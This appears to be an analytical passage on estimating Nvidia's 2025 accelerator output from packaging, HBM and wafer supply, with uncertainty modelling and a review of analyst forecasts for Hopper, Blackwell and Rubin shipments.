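Epoch AI's table of chip sales lists 3.28 million Nvidia accelerators for the first three quarters of 2025, broken down by model. For the fourth quarter, *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) cites an Epoch AI figure of 2,957,362 H100-equivalents, which is about 1.2 million accelerators. In the table below, 63 percent of these are B300s, which is Epoch AI's estimate, and 5 percent are Hoppers, which is a guess. The unsold stock comes from the inventory estimates in the previous section.

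| Millions of accelerators, 2025 | Sold | Finished but unsold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| H20 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| B200 | 1.69 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| B300 | 1.51 | 0.49 | 2.00 |
| All | 4.47 | 1.99 | 6.46 |

The total is higher than the earlier figure of under six million because that figure left out unsold Blackwells. On average, an accelerator in this mix has 1.6 compute dies and 194 gigabytes of HBM (assuming 141 gigabytes for every H100 or H200 and 96 for every H20). A packaging wafer holds 19.3 of them.

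Accelerators finished in 2025 entered packaging about two months earlier, so the estimate should use the supply figures adjusted for that delay, which are 582,000 packaging wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that AMD, Google and Amazon used about 28.5 percent of the packaging and 21 percent of the HBM. That left at most 416,000 wafers and $25 billion of memory for Nvidia. For logic, a ten-week delay gives about 2.07 million 5-nanometre wafers, a ceiling so high that subtracting other customers' wafers isn't worthwhile.

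| Input | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2.07 million wafers × 60 dies × 70% die yield / 1.6 dies × 95% packaging yield | 52 million |
| HBM | $25 billion / ($15 × 194 GB) × 95% | 8.2 million |
| Packaging | 416,000 wafers × 19.3 × 95% | 7.6 million |

Packaging capacity limited production more than any other input, and Nvidia had enough of it to have made about 7.6 million accelerators. Subtracting the two million that Nvidia finished but did not sell leaves 5.6 million, a quarter more than the 4.5 million that Epoch AI estimates from revenue.

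The most likely reason for the gap is that the calculation assigns Nvidia all the packaging that the other three designers did not use. Epoch AI cannot attribute about 13 percent of the year's packaging supply to any of the four. Smaller designers used some of it, and some may have gone unused. Assigning Nvidia only the 58.5 percent that Epoch AI attributes to it would lower the estimate to 6.2 million made and 4.2 million sold. But Epoch AI calculated that share from its estimate of Nvidia's sales, so using it to get a closer match would be circular.

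### Twelve accelerators per wafer

Dividing the 4.5 million accelerators Nvidia sold in 2025 by Epoch AI's figure of 377,000 CoWoS wafers gives about 12 per wafer. This looks like a mistake, since a wafer holds 16 B300s or 28 H100s, and the mix Nvidia sold would average about 18. Packaging losses of 5 percent would lower that average only to 17.

The two numbers count different accelerators. The 377,000 wafers include those for accelerators that Nvidia had not sold, or not even finished, by the end of the year. They also exclude packaging done in late 2024 for accelerators sold in early 2025. These adjustments account for nearly all of the difference:

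| | Accelerators | Packaging wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2025 | 4.47 million | 258,000 |
| Sold in 2025 but packaged in 2024 | −0.81 million | −40,000 |
| Unsold H20s packaged in 2025 | 0.34 million | 13,000 |
| Unsold H200s packaged in 2025 | 0.63 million | 24,000 |
| Unsold Blackwells | 0.70 million | 46,000 |
| Still in packaging or testing | 0.96 million | 63,000 |
| Total | 6.29 million | 364,000 |

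The total is within 4 percent of 377,000 wafers. Dividing 6.29 million by 377,000 gives 16.7 per wafer, which is possible for a mixture of Blackwells and Hoppers.

The inventory figures date from late January 2026, which causes two errors. They omit accelerators that TSMC packaged in 2025 but Nvidia sold in the first weeks of January. They also include some accelerators that entered packaging only in January and should not be counted. At Nvidia's sales rate, these errors are similar in size, so they largely cancel.

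This reconciliation explains the quotient but doesn't test the 4.5 million, because Epoch AI derived the 377,000 wafers from the same sales estimate. If the sales estimate were 20 percent too high, the wafer count would also be 20 percent too high.

### Many small chips or fewer large ones

The ceiling of 7.6 million holds only for one product mix. With the same inputs, Nvidia could have made more accelerators by choosing smaller ones, so the real limit is a set of possible combinations. Finding the largest output in that set is a problem in linear programming:

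maximise Σ vᵢNᵢ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼNᵢ ≤ Sⱼ for every input j

Here Nᵢ is the number of accelerators of model i, aᵢⱼ is the amount of input j used per accelerator, including losses, and Sⱼ is the supply of that input. The weight vᵢ is 1 if the analyst wants to maximise the number of accelerators, or the model's H100-equivalent rating if the analyst wants to maximise total computing power.

Suppose Nvidia had made only H200s and B300s from its 416,000 wafers and $25 billion of memory. A B300 takes as much packaging as 1.75 H200s, and as much memory as about two. These are the corners of the possible set, where the maximum of such a problem always lies:

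| Plan | H200s | B300s | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only H200s | 11.1 million | 0 | 11.1 million | 11.1 million |
| Both inputs fully used | 10.1 million | 0.55 million | 10.7 million | 11.5 million |
| Only B300s | 0 | 5.5 million | 5.5 million | 14 million |

The plan with the most accelerators has the least computing power. Packaging limits output when nearly all the accelerators are H200s, but memory limits it once Nvidia makes more than about half a million B300s.

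Revenue doesn't show which plan Nvidia would choose. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices of about $25,600 for an H200 and $43,000 for a B300, the H200s would bring in about $280 billion and the B300s about $240 billion. However, Nvidia could hardly have sold 11 million H200s at that price when customers wanted Blackwells.

An analyst can shrink the set by adding what is known about the mix. If at least three million of the accelerators were Blackwells, the maximum falls from 11.1 million to 8.8 million. This assumes all three million were B200s, which use less memory than B300s, so the result is still an upper bound. TSMC also couldn't freely switch packaging lines between the H200's CoWoS-S and the B300's CoWoS-L within the year. With separate capacity figures for the two processes, the analyst could replace the single packaging limit with two tighter ones.

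TrendForce cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026 from 29 to 22 percent, according to I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments*. If the rest are all B300s and a wafer holds 16 B300s or 10 Rubins, the same wafers would yield about 4 percent more accelerators but 6 percent less computing power after this change. The figure of 10 Rubins comes from *物理约束* (2025), a personal blog, but it is close to the nine assumed earlier.

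In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly Google moved to newer TPUs and about the profit margins of Broadcom, which supplies them. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5 percent but their estimated computing power by 36 percent, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

### Ten thousand draws

The estimate so far uses one value for each assumption. To get a range, Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random:

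1. For each uncertain quantity, such as a wafer price or a yield, the program draws a value from a triangular distribution. The probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest.
2. It draws each quantity independently, so a high wafer price makes a high yield neither more nor less likely.
3. It calculates how much of each input every type of chip used, and divides by that draw's supply.
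4. After 10,000 draws, it sorts the results and reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

An analyst estimating output from the ceilings set by each input would take the smallest ceiling in each draw, then find the median of those values across all draws. This allows the input that limits production to differ between draws.

The ends of a triangular distribution lie outside its 5th and 95th percentiles. For example, Epoch AI gives a range of 30 to 70 percent for the HBM share of Nvidia's GPU-related raw materials. If 30 and 70 are meant as the 5th and 95th percentiles, the triangle has to run from about 21 to 79. A program that used 30 and 70 as the ends instead would put 90 percent of its draws between about 36 and 64, making the range about a third too narrow.

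Using more than 10,000 draws would add little precision. With 10,000 draws, random sampling moves the share of results below the reported 5th percentile by only about 0.2 percentage points. Wrong assumptions cause much larger errors, which more draws can't reduce.

### When errors are shared

When estimates are added together, independent errors partly cancel, so the total has a narrower range than it would if the errors were shared. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI gives 90 percent ranges of 298,000 to 404,000 for B200s and 461,000 to 638,000 for B300s. If the errors are independent, the range for the total is roughly 794,000 to 1 million. If they move together, it is about 760,000 to 1.04 million, more than a third wider. The errors probably move together to some extent, because overestimating Blackwell prices would make both counts too low.

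The same problem arises when adding quarters. Suppose each quarter's estimate has a standard deviation s, as a percentage, and every pair of quarters has the correlation ρ. If the quarters are equally large, the standard deviation of the annual total is

s × √((1 + 3ρ)/4)

If the error s in each quarter's estimate is 10 percent, the error in the annual total is 5 percent when the quarterly errors are independent, 7.9 percent when their correlation is 0.5, and 10 percent when all four quarters share the same error. The annual total is therefore more reliable when the errors are in timing, because they cancel between quarters, than when the price is wrong, because that error doesn't cancel.

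Several inputs to the Nvidia estimate probably have shared errors:

- **Analyst sources.** Epoch AI takes its CoWoS capacities for the ends of both 2024 and 2025 from the same SemiWiki list, although TrendForce also supports the second. If both figures were off by an independent 7 percent, the capacity for 2025 would be off by about 5 percent. If the list had a consistent bias, the full 7 percent would remain.
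- **Yields.** The B200 and B300 use the same logic process and the same type of packaging. When a change of mask fixed an early fault in CoWoS-L, it affected all Blackwell packages. Drawing a separate yield for each model would let errors cancel that in reality occur together.
- **Capacity and price reports.** A bank might work out a wafer price by dividing TSMC's revenue by its own estimate of the number of wafers. An analyst who then divided the revenue by that price would only get the bank's wafer estimate back.

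One remedy is for the program to draw one error for the SemiWiki list, apply it to every year's capacity, and then add a smaller independent error for each year.

Epoch AI uses another method to split Hopper sales into H100s and H200s. It randomly draws possible transitions between the two models, each defined by when H200s reached half of shipments, how fast the change was and where the H200 share levelled off. It then gives more weight to draws that fit six pieces of evidence, including a total of about two million H200s made. This weighting makes the timing, speed and final share depend on each other, since a late transition can fit the total only if it was fast or the H200 share levelled off high enough.

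Reweighting can also create false confidence. Four of the six pieces of evidence rest at least partly on TrendForce's reports. If the weights treat all six as independent, one mistake by TrendForce could count four times.

The range is widest when every input is assumed to be wrong in the least favorable direction at once. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of component spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Varying only the cost of memory gives a range of 60 to 67 percent. Setting memory at one extreme and the other three costs at the opposite extreme gives 54 to 73 percent. All four costs are unlikely to be that far off at once, so the wider range is useful as a stress test rather than as a 90 percent interval.

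### Why the smallest ceiling averages below each one

Suppose memory and packaging would each support an estimated five million accelerators, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, or 500,000. The best estimate of output is below five million, because output reaches that level only if both limits are at least that high. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is one in four, and it falls to one in eight with a third such limit.

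For normally distributed ceilings with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a correlation of ρ between any two, the average of the smallest is

two ceilings: μ − 0.564σ√(1 − ρ)

three ceilings: μ − 0.846σ√(1 − ρ)

| Correlation | Two ceilings | Three ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.72 million | 4.58 million |
| 0.5 | 4.80 million | 4.70 million |
| 0.9 | 4.91 million | 4.87 million |
| 1 | 5.00 million | 5.00 million |

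Taking the smallest of the central values overestimates output, by 6 percent with two independent ceilings and 9 percent with three. A simulation that takes the minimum within each draw avoids this error, but it will underestimate output if it wrongly treats the ceilings as independent.

Correlation affects the top of the range even more. The 95th percentile of the minimum is 5.38 million if the two ceilings are independent and 5.82 million if they are perfectly correlated. Anyone using the range to judge whether a company could have made 5.6 million accelerators would reach opposite conclusions in the two cases.

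In the Nvidia example, the ceilings are 7.6 million accelerators for packaging and 8.2 million for memory. The logic ceiling, at 52 million, is too high to affect the estimate. If the packaging and memory ceilings have independent errors of 10 percent, the smaller of the two averages 7.4 million, with a 90 percent range of about 6.3 to 8.5 million. If the errors are perfectly correlated, packaging is always the lower ceiling, and the average is 7.6 million with a range of 6.4 to 8.9 million. Since the true correlation is unknown, an analyst could report 6.3 to 8.9 million. Subtracting two million unsold accelerators gives 4.3 to 6.9 million sold. Epoch AI's figure of 4.5 million is near the bottom of that range.

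### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones deserve more research. The starting point is again 7.6 million accelerators made:

| Assumption | Range tried | Accelerators made |
|---|---|---|
| HBM price per gigabyte | $10–20 | 6.1–7.6 million |
| Share of packaging available to Nvidia | 58.5–71.5% | 6.2–7.6 million |
| Year-end packaging capacity | low and high ends of reported ranges | 7.1–8.2 million |
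| Share of Hoppers in output | 30–50% | 7.3–8.0 million |
| Packaging yield | 90–99% | 7.2–7.9 million |
| Delay from packaging to sale | 6–10 weeks | 7.4–7.8 million |
| Blackwells per packaging wafer | 15–16 | 7.3–7.6 million |
| Logic die yield | 50–85% | 7.6 million |

The $10–20 range for HBM prices comes from Epoch AI's notes on chip sales. The price has a large effect even though memory doesn't limit output at $15. At $20, the same spending buys less memory, and the memory ceiling falls below the packaging ceiling. At $10, the memory ceiling rises to about 12 million, but packaging still limits output to 7.6 million.

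Logic yield, a well-known uncertainty in chipmaking, has no effect here because even the lowest yield leaves enough dies for well over 30 million accelerators. It would matter for Huawei or in a year when logic was the binding input, so an analyst should repeat the ranking for each company and year. The table also shows the effect of changing only one assumption at a time, so it leaves out combined effects, such as expensive memory and low packaging yields both reducing the memory ceiling.

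Nvidia's packaging allocation is among the largest uncertainties for 2026. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need about 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). DIGITIMES later reported that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Assuming TrendForce's revised product mix and a 95 percent yield, 595,000 wafers would make 8 million accelerators and 850,000 would make 11.4 million. Any of these wafers that Nvidia uses for processors and switches would reduce both totals.

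### Epoch AI's two versions

A simulation's range covers uncertainty about a model's inputs, but not about the model itself. Comparing Epoch AI's shorter account of its 2025 component estimates with its detailed methodology gives a rough idea of how large the uncertainty about the model is.

| | Shorter account | Detailed methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from logic wafer to sale | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
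| Unfinished chips that already have memory and packaging | 50% | 70% |
| Treatment of Nvidia's inventory | change over the year | January 2026 balance, divided between quarters |
| Packaging supply | 580,000–625,000 wafers | about 645,000 wafers |
| HBM supply | $31.6 billion | $35 billion |
| Four designers' share of logic | about 12% | about 10% |
| Their share of packaging | over 90% | about 87% |
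| Their share of HBM | over 90% | about 90% |

Epoch AI also gives intermediate figures, with a logic delay of 12 weeks in its FAQ and a logic share of about 11 percent in its announcement of the data.

Much of the difference in the logic share comes from the choice of supply period. The shorter version counts about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, because it assumes a longer delay and so includes wafers from earlier in 2024, when TSMC made fewer. The detailed version's quarterly figures add up to 3.8 million. Dividing the same chips by the smaller supply would raise the share from 10 to about 11.4 percent. The versions' packaging estimates are closer than their shares suggest, at 540,000 wafers (90 percent of 600,000) and 561,000 (87 percent of 645,000).

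An analyst who can't tell which version is better can include both in the error bar. The combined variance is the average variance within the versions plus the variance between them. Suppose the two logic shares, 10 and 12 percent, each had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and received equal weight. The variance between them would also be 1, so the combined standard deviation would be √2, or about 1.4 points, which makes the range about 40 percent wider than either version's own.

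Even that is probably too narrow, because the same organisation produced both versions from largely the same data, and any mistake in that data affects both. Both also rely on Nvidia's balance sheet for unfinished chips. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC can hold partly processed wafers that become the customer's property only when TSMC completes them. Nvidia's inventory would not include such wafers, so neither version would count them.

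One of Epoch AI's past corrections shows how large such errors can get. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most chip numbers a range that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median. In March 2026, Epoch AI used figures disclosed by Amazon to cut its estimate of total Trainium2 production from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its changelog. The new estimate was below the bottom of a typical range around the old one, which would have been about 1.7 million. Epoch AI had inferred the old estimate from Amazon's data centres, and drawing more samples from that model would not have revealed that the inference was wrong.

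## How well analysts estimated Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell output

Nvidia has disclosed rough totals for its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, so past forecasts can be checked against them. Most forecasts of Hopper output were too low. For Blackwell, analysts forecast the number of racks more often than the number of accelerators, and their early figures were far too high.

### What to score a forecast against

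The most direct evidence is Jensen Huang's October 2025 statement, which comes to four million Hoppers and three million Blackwells outside China. But these figures are round and cumulative, so they don't show how many accelerators Nvidia sold in a particular year.

Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the average price of an accelerator gives an estimate of how many it sold each year. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's compute revenue, excluding networking, which was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the next. It estimates that the average Hopper accelerator sold for about $30,700 in 2023 and $28,200 in 2024. These prices are uncertain by 10 to 15 percent either way because Nvidia sells some accelerators inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per accelerator.

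| Through October 2025, excluding China | Huang | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

Epoch AI's combined total is more accurate than its estimate for either generation, so it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. That would explain only about half of its Blackwell underestimate, because the 300,000 extra Hoppers represent roughly $9 billion, enough to buy about 220,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper versions.

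The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its model use higher prices than intended. The corrected model gave a higher Hopper total than Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back to almost what it was before the fix. The Blackwell comparison is a fairer test because Epoch AI did not adjust its estimate to close the gap.

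Later reconstructions, such as a bank's count of racks in December, can also serve as a standard for judging the original forecasts. They use more information than the forecasts did, but they are still estimates.

### Hopper forecasts from 2023

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia was ramping up to more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023*, the Financial Times gave a figure of 550,000 for all of 2023, citing insiders linked to Nvidia and TSMC. The same site's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024* says people familiar with Nvidia's plans told the Financial Times to expect 1.5 to 2 million in 2024.

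The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped over 300,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2023 and expected similar numbers in the following quarters, or about 1.2 million a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Its estimate for the third quarter was about 500,000 GPUs, which Club386's *Nvidia sold 500,000 AI GPUs, Meta and Microsoft purchased most* describes as a total for H100s and A100s, the previous flagship. TechInsights, another research firm, estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs of all kinds in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics.

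Revenue gives annual totals to compare with these figures. If H100s brought in 60 to 80 percent of compute revenue in the year to January 2024, Nvidia sold between 760,000 and 1 million of them. For the following year, subtracting software, H20s and the first Blackwells leaves revenue of about $75 billion, which implies sales of about 2.7 million H100s and H200s. Epoch AI's price range for 2024 gives 2.3 to 3 million.

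| Source and figure | What it counts | Basis | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: over 400,000 a quarter | H100s, rate during the ramp | Supply-chain research | About 670,000 a quarter in the year to January 2025, including H200s |
| Financial Times: 550,000 | H100s, 2023 | Insiders | 760,000 to 1 million |
| Financial Times: 1.5–2 million | H100s, 2024 | People familiar with Nvidia's plans | About 2.7 million, including H200s |
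| Omdia: over 300,000 | H100s, second quarter of 2023 | Market research | Probably too high |
| Omdia: about 500,000 | A100s and H100s, third quarter of 2023 | Market research | Plausible |
| TechInsights: 3.76 million | All data-centre GPUs, 2023 | Market research | No matching total |

The 2024 forecast was further off if it covered every product made from the H100's die, because that would add about a million H20s. The figure from Patel and colleagues was correct as a minimum, but Nvidia went well past it.

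The forecasts were low mainly because packaging capacity grew faster than expected. In mid-2023, DigiTimes expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to grow from 8,000 wafers a month to 11,000 at the end of the year and about 20,000 at the end of 2024, with about half going to Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. Later reports put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024. Half of the expected capacity would have given Nvidia about 93,000 wafers in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000.

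Nvidia was ready to use the extra packaging capacity. It had ordered compute dies well before it could package them, and Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC was storing them in a die bank. Logic wafers were easy to get because the factories that made the dies were running at less than 70 percent of capacity.

Forecasts of packaging capacity had improved by 2024. TrendForce projected that CoWoS capacity would grow by 150 percent that year and by more than 70 percent in 2025, according to TechPowerUp. The midpoints of the later reports give growth of 159 and 87 percent. However, TrendForce also expected the B200 to have 288 gigabytes of memory, and it came with 192. Dividing the HBM supply by 288 gigabytes would have underestimated the number of B200s by a third.

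### What Omdia and TechInsights counted

Omdia's third-quarter figure included both A100s and H100s, but APH Networks' *Nvidia Reportedly Sold 500,000 H100 AI GPUs in Q3 Alone* soon relayed it as more than half a million H100s. At $30,700 each, 500,000 H100s would have cost $15.4 billion, more than Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue of $14.5 billion that quarter. A mix of the two chips fits much better, since compute revenue was probably about $12 billion, which would correspond to roughly 320,000 H100s and 180,000 A100s.

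Omdia's second-quarter figure is harder to defend. Nvidia had $10.3 billion of data-centre revenue in the three months to July 2023, of which perhaps $8.2 to $8.8 billion came from compute. Even if all of that compute revenue had come from H100s, it would amount to only 270,000 to 285,000 of them at Epoch AI's average price. Omdia's quarter also ended a month earlier, when sales were lower.

Omdia also said that Nvidia had shipped 900 tons of H100s, a figure it calculated by multiplying its own estimate of 300,000 accelerators by an assumed weight of about 3 kilograms each. The tonnage is therefore not separate evidence of how many Nvidia shipped. Tom's Hardware thought 1.84 kilograms was more realistic. Dividing the 900 tons by that weight would raise the estimate to 490,000 accelerators without any new information.

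TechInsights' total of 3.76 million GPUs can't be used to check H100 forecasts, because most of those GPUs must have been cheaper cards. Dividing Nvidia's compute revenue for the year by that total gives about $10,300 per GPU, a third of the price of an H100.

### Blackwell forecasts in racks

For Blackwell, banks mostly forecast the number of server racks, using information from the Taiwanese companies that assemble them. In mid-2024, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to ship 60,000 to 70,000 GB200 servers a year, worth $210 billion, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley*. That value assumes the top of the bank's shipment and price ranges, 70,000 servers at $3 million each. The bottom of both ranges, 60,000 servers at $2 million each, would give $120 billion.

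That forecast included both NVL72 racks, which hold 72 accelerators, and racks that hold only 36, so it could represent anywhere from 2.2 million to 5 million accelerators. SemiAnalysis expected most customers to take the smaller racks in pairs, but the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo later reported that Nvidia had dropped the paired design, according to TechPowerUp. A customer who switched from a pair to one NVL72 would get the same number of accelerators in half as many racks.

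Later forecasts for 2025 were lower:

| Date | Source | Racks in 2025 | Reason or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Analysts cited by DigiTimes | 50,000–80,000 | Not given |
| January 2025 | Analysts cited by DigiTimes | 25,000–35,000 | Not given |
| January 2025 | Ming-Chi Kuo | 25,000–35,000 | Repeated delays |
| February 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 20,000–25,000, cut from 30,000–35,000 | Weaker demand |
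| February 2025 | HSBC | 30,000, cut from 35,000 | Slow production ramp |
| December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 27,300, cut from 28,000 | Deliveries by rack makers |

The DigiTimes figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*, Kuo's from Wallstreetcn's *Tianfeng Securities Guo Mingqi* (2025), and HSBC's from Saleem's *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA’s GB200, B200*. Morgan Stanley's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in November* (2025) is the closest to a final count, but it includes a forecast for December.

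The earliest NVL72 forecasts were 1.8 to 2.9 times the figure of 27,300 racks, and the January revisions were about right. Morgan Stanley cut its forecast too far in February because, according to SemiWiki, it was worried about more efficient AI models and slower growth in Microsoft's capital spending. But demand held up, and Nvidia's compute revenue in the nine months to October 2025 was larger than in the whole previous fiscal year.

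Kuo got the number right but was too pessimistic in thinking that mass shipments might not begin until the first half of 2026. Rack makers shipped about 1,000 racks in the first quarter of 2025 and 1,500 in April alone, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments*. Morgan Stanley's *Why did GB200 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025) reported that deliveries fell from about 2,500 in June to 2,000 in July. They reached about 5,500 in November, although TrendForce had expected deliveries to peak in the second or third quarter.

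TrendForce also forecast that Blackwell would make up more than 80 percent of Nvidia's high-end accelerator shipments in 2025, TechPowerUp reported in 2024. The sales estimates in the previous section put the share at 72 percent with H20s and 81 percent without them, so by these estimates the forecast was right only if TrendForce didn't count the H20 as high-end. Export rules raised the share that includes H20s, which would have been 63 percent if Nvidia had been able to sell the H20s left in its warehouses.

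### The production fault of 2024

Blackwell's first delay came from the chip and its package. According to Zhitong (2024), Morgan Stanley said in August 2024 that Nvidia had to relax a performance threshold slightly when it put two dies in one package, and that the yield of the new CoWoS-L process was low and unstable. The bank did not expect a major redesign or a delay of several quarters.

Nvidia fixed the fault by changing a mask, the template from which a lithography machine prints one layer of a chip. A new mask can't repair wafers that already have the faulty layer, so such a fix takes weeks to reach finished products. At the end of August, Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia had fixed the problem and expected to ship several billion dollars' worth of Blackwells in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI dates the recovery in yield to late 2024.

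Morgan Stanley was right about the length of the delay. Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwells in the quarter to January 2025, or about 300,000 chips at $37,000 each. In the next quarter, Blackwells made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue, which implies roughly 670,000 more chips sold.

The bank's volume forecast is harder to judge because its unit is unclear. It expected 400,000 to 500,000 GB200s to leave the supply chain in late 2024. If it meant accelerators, the forecast fits sales over the next few months. But a GB200 is strictly a board with two accelerators, and on that reading the forecast was for 800,000 to a million accelerators, which was far too high.

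### Accelerators waiting for racks

Later problems delayed the racks. An NVL72 uses up to 120 kilowatts, and overheating reportedly forced Nvidia to redesign it several times (AleksandarK, *NVIDIA "Blackwell" NVL72 Servers Reportedly Require Redesign Amid Overheating Problems*). TrendForce also blamed the delays on the demanding connections between accelerators. These problems could delay a data centre without reducing how many accelerators TSMC packaged.

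They may not reduce Nvidia's sales at first, either. *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023) traces an H100 order through the supply chain in an invented, deliberately slow example. In this example, Nvidia records revenue in July, when it ships boards of eight H100s to a server maker, four to five months after production starts. The server maker records its own revenue in October, and a cloud company starts renting out the servers in November.

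By the end of October 2025, Nvidia had shipped three million Blackwell accelerators. If Morgan Stanley's total is right and December's deliveries were similar to November's, customers had received about 16,300 racks by then, which held only 1.2 million accelerators. The racks delivered in November and December would hold another 800,000, many of which Nvidia had probably already shipped. The remaining million would have gone into smaller servers, racks from other manufacturers, or stock.

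Halving a rack forecast therefore doesn't halve the accelerator forecast. Even after the January cut, Tom's Hardware calculated that 35,000 racks would contain 2.52 million accelerators, not counting those in servers with Intel or AMD processors. Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2025 imply 3.2 million Blackwells, and 27,300 racks would hold only 61 percent of them.

### Agreement between analysts

Epoch AI compares its estimates of CoWoS use with those of JP Morgan, another bank:

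| CoWoS wafers | JP Morgan | Epoch AI | JP Morgan's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 192,000 | 187,000 | +3% |
| AMD, 2024 | 45,000 | 49,000 | −8% |
| AMD, 2025 | 52,000 | 55,000 | −5% |
| Broadcom or Google, 2024 | 70,000 | 51,000 | +37% |
| Broadcom or Google, 2025 | 96,000 | 81,000 | +19% |

Some of the disagreement in the last two rows arises because JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's customers, while Epoch AI's covers only Google's TPUs. Meta's reported spending with Broadcom in 2024 was about 14 percent of Google's. If packaging use was proportional to spending, adding Meta would raise Epoch AI's 2024 figure to 58,000, which would close only a third of the gap. If Google accounted for 90 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2025, the same adjustment would raise Epoch AI's figure for that year to 90,000 and close more than half of the gap.

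The close match for Nvidia is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose each analyst's estimate is the true number plus an error c that both share and an error e of their own:

estimate₁ − estimate₂ = (true + c + e₁) − (true + c + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

JP Morgan's method isn't public, but any analyst of Nvidia is likely to use the company's reported revenue and the same few reports about TSMC's capacity. Errors that two estimates share cancel out when we compare them, so a difference of 3 percent doesn't measure the size of those errors.

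The overlap between Epoch AI's and SemiWiki's estimates is more obvious. Both put Google's share of CoWoS demand in 2025 at 13 percent, and their figures for AMD are 8 and 8.6 percent, but Epoch AI took its capacity figures from SemiWiki. If those capacity figures are too low, the shares Epoch AI calculates from them will be too high. Similarly, the DigiTimes analysts and Kuo gave the same range for racks in January 2025, but Kuo may have been one of those analysts.

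Analysts can also draw different conclusions from the same orders. Nomura warned that Nvidia might cut its orders for the older CoWoS-S process by up to 80 percent in 2025 because demand for Hopper was weakening. According to Wccftech, Morgan Stanley said that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity, which Nvidia could convert to CoWoS-L. Both could be true. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total use of CoWoS doubled in 2025, although an investor who read only Nomura's warning might have expected Nvidia's output to fall.

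Forecasts made before a company discloses its output test analysts' accuracy better than estimates that agree with the disclosure afterwards. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year. Amazon's disclosure a year later implies almost exactly that number, while Epoch AI's first estimate of the total was far too high.

### The 2026 forecasts so far

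In December 2025, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 from 60,000–70,000 racks to 70,000–80,000 (Wallstreetcn, *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?*, 2025). In late November 2026, Nomura cut its estimate for the year from 62,000 racks to 60,000 (杨, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, 2026). If Nomura is right, Morgan Stanley's increase was a mistake, and its new forecast was 17 to 33 percent too high.

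Nomura cut its forecast for Rubin accelerators much more, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, and blamed the change of generation and shortages of memory and other parts. The rack forecast fell by only 3 percent because NVL72 racks can also hold Blackwells. Nomura expects some of the delayed racks to arrive in early 2027, and EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that Nomura raised its 2027 rack forecast to 75,000. Nvidia had said two weeks earlier that Rubin racks were already in production and shipping, so the cut concerns how many will arrive by December 31.

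TrendForce had lowered Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end shipments earlier in the year. It also cut Hopper's share from 10 to 7 percent because of uncertainty about exports to China, according to I-Connect007. That caution was justified, because the first H200s shipped to China under the new licences made up less than 1 percent of the quarter's $89 billion in revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). At $27,000 each, that is fewer than 33,000 accelerators, compared with reported orders for more than two million.

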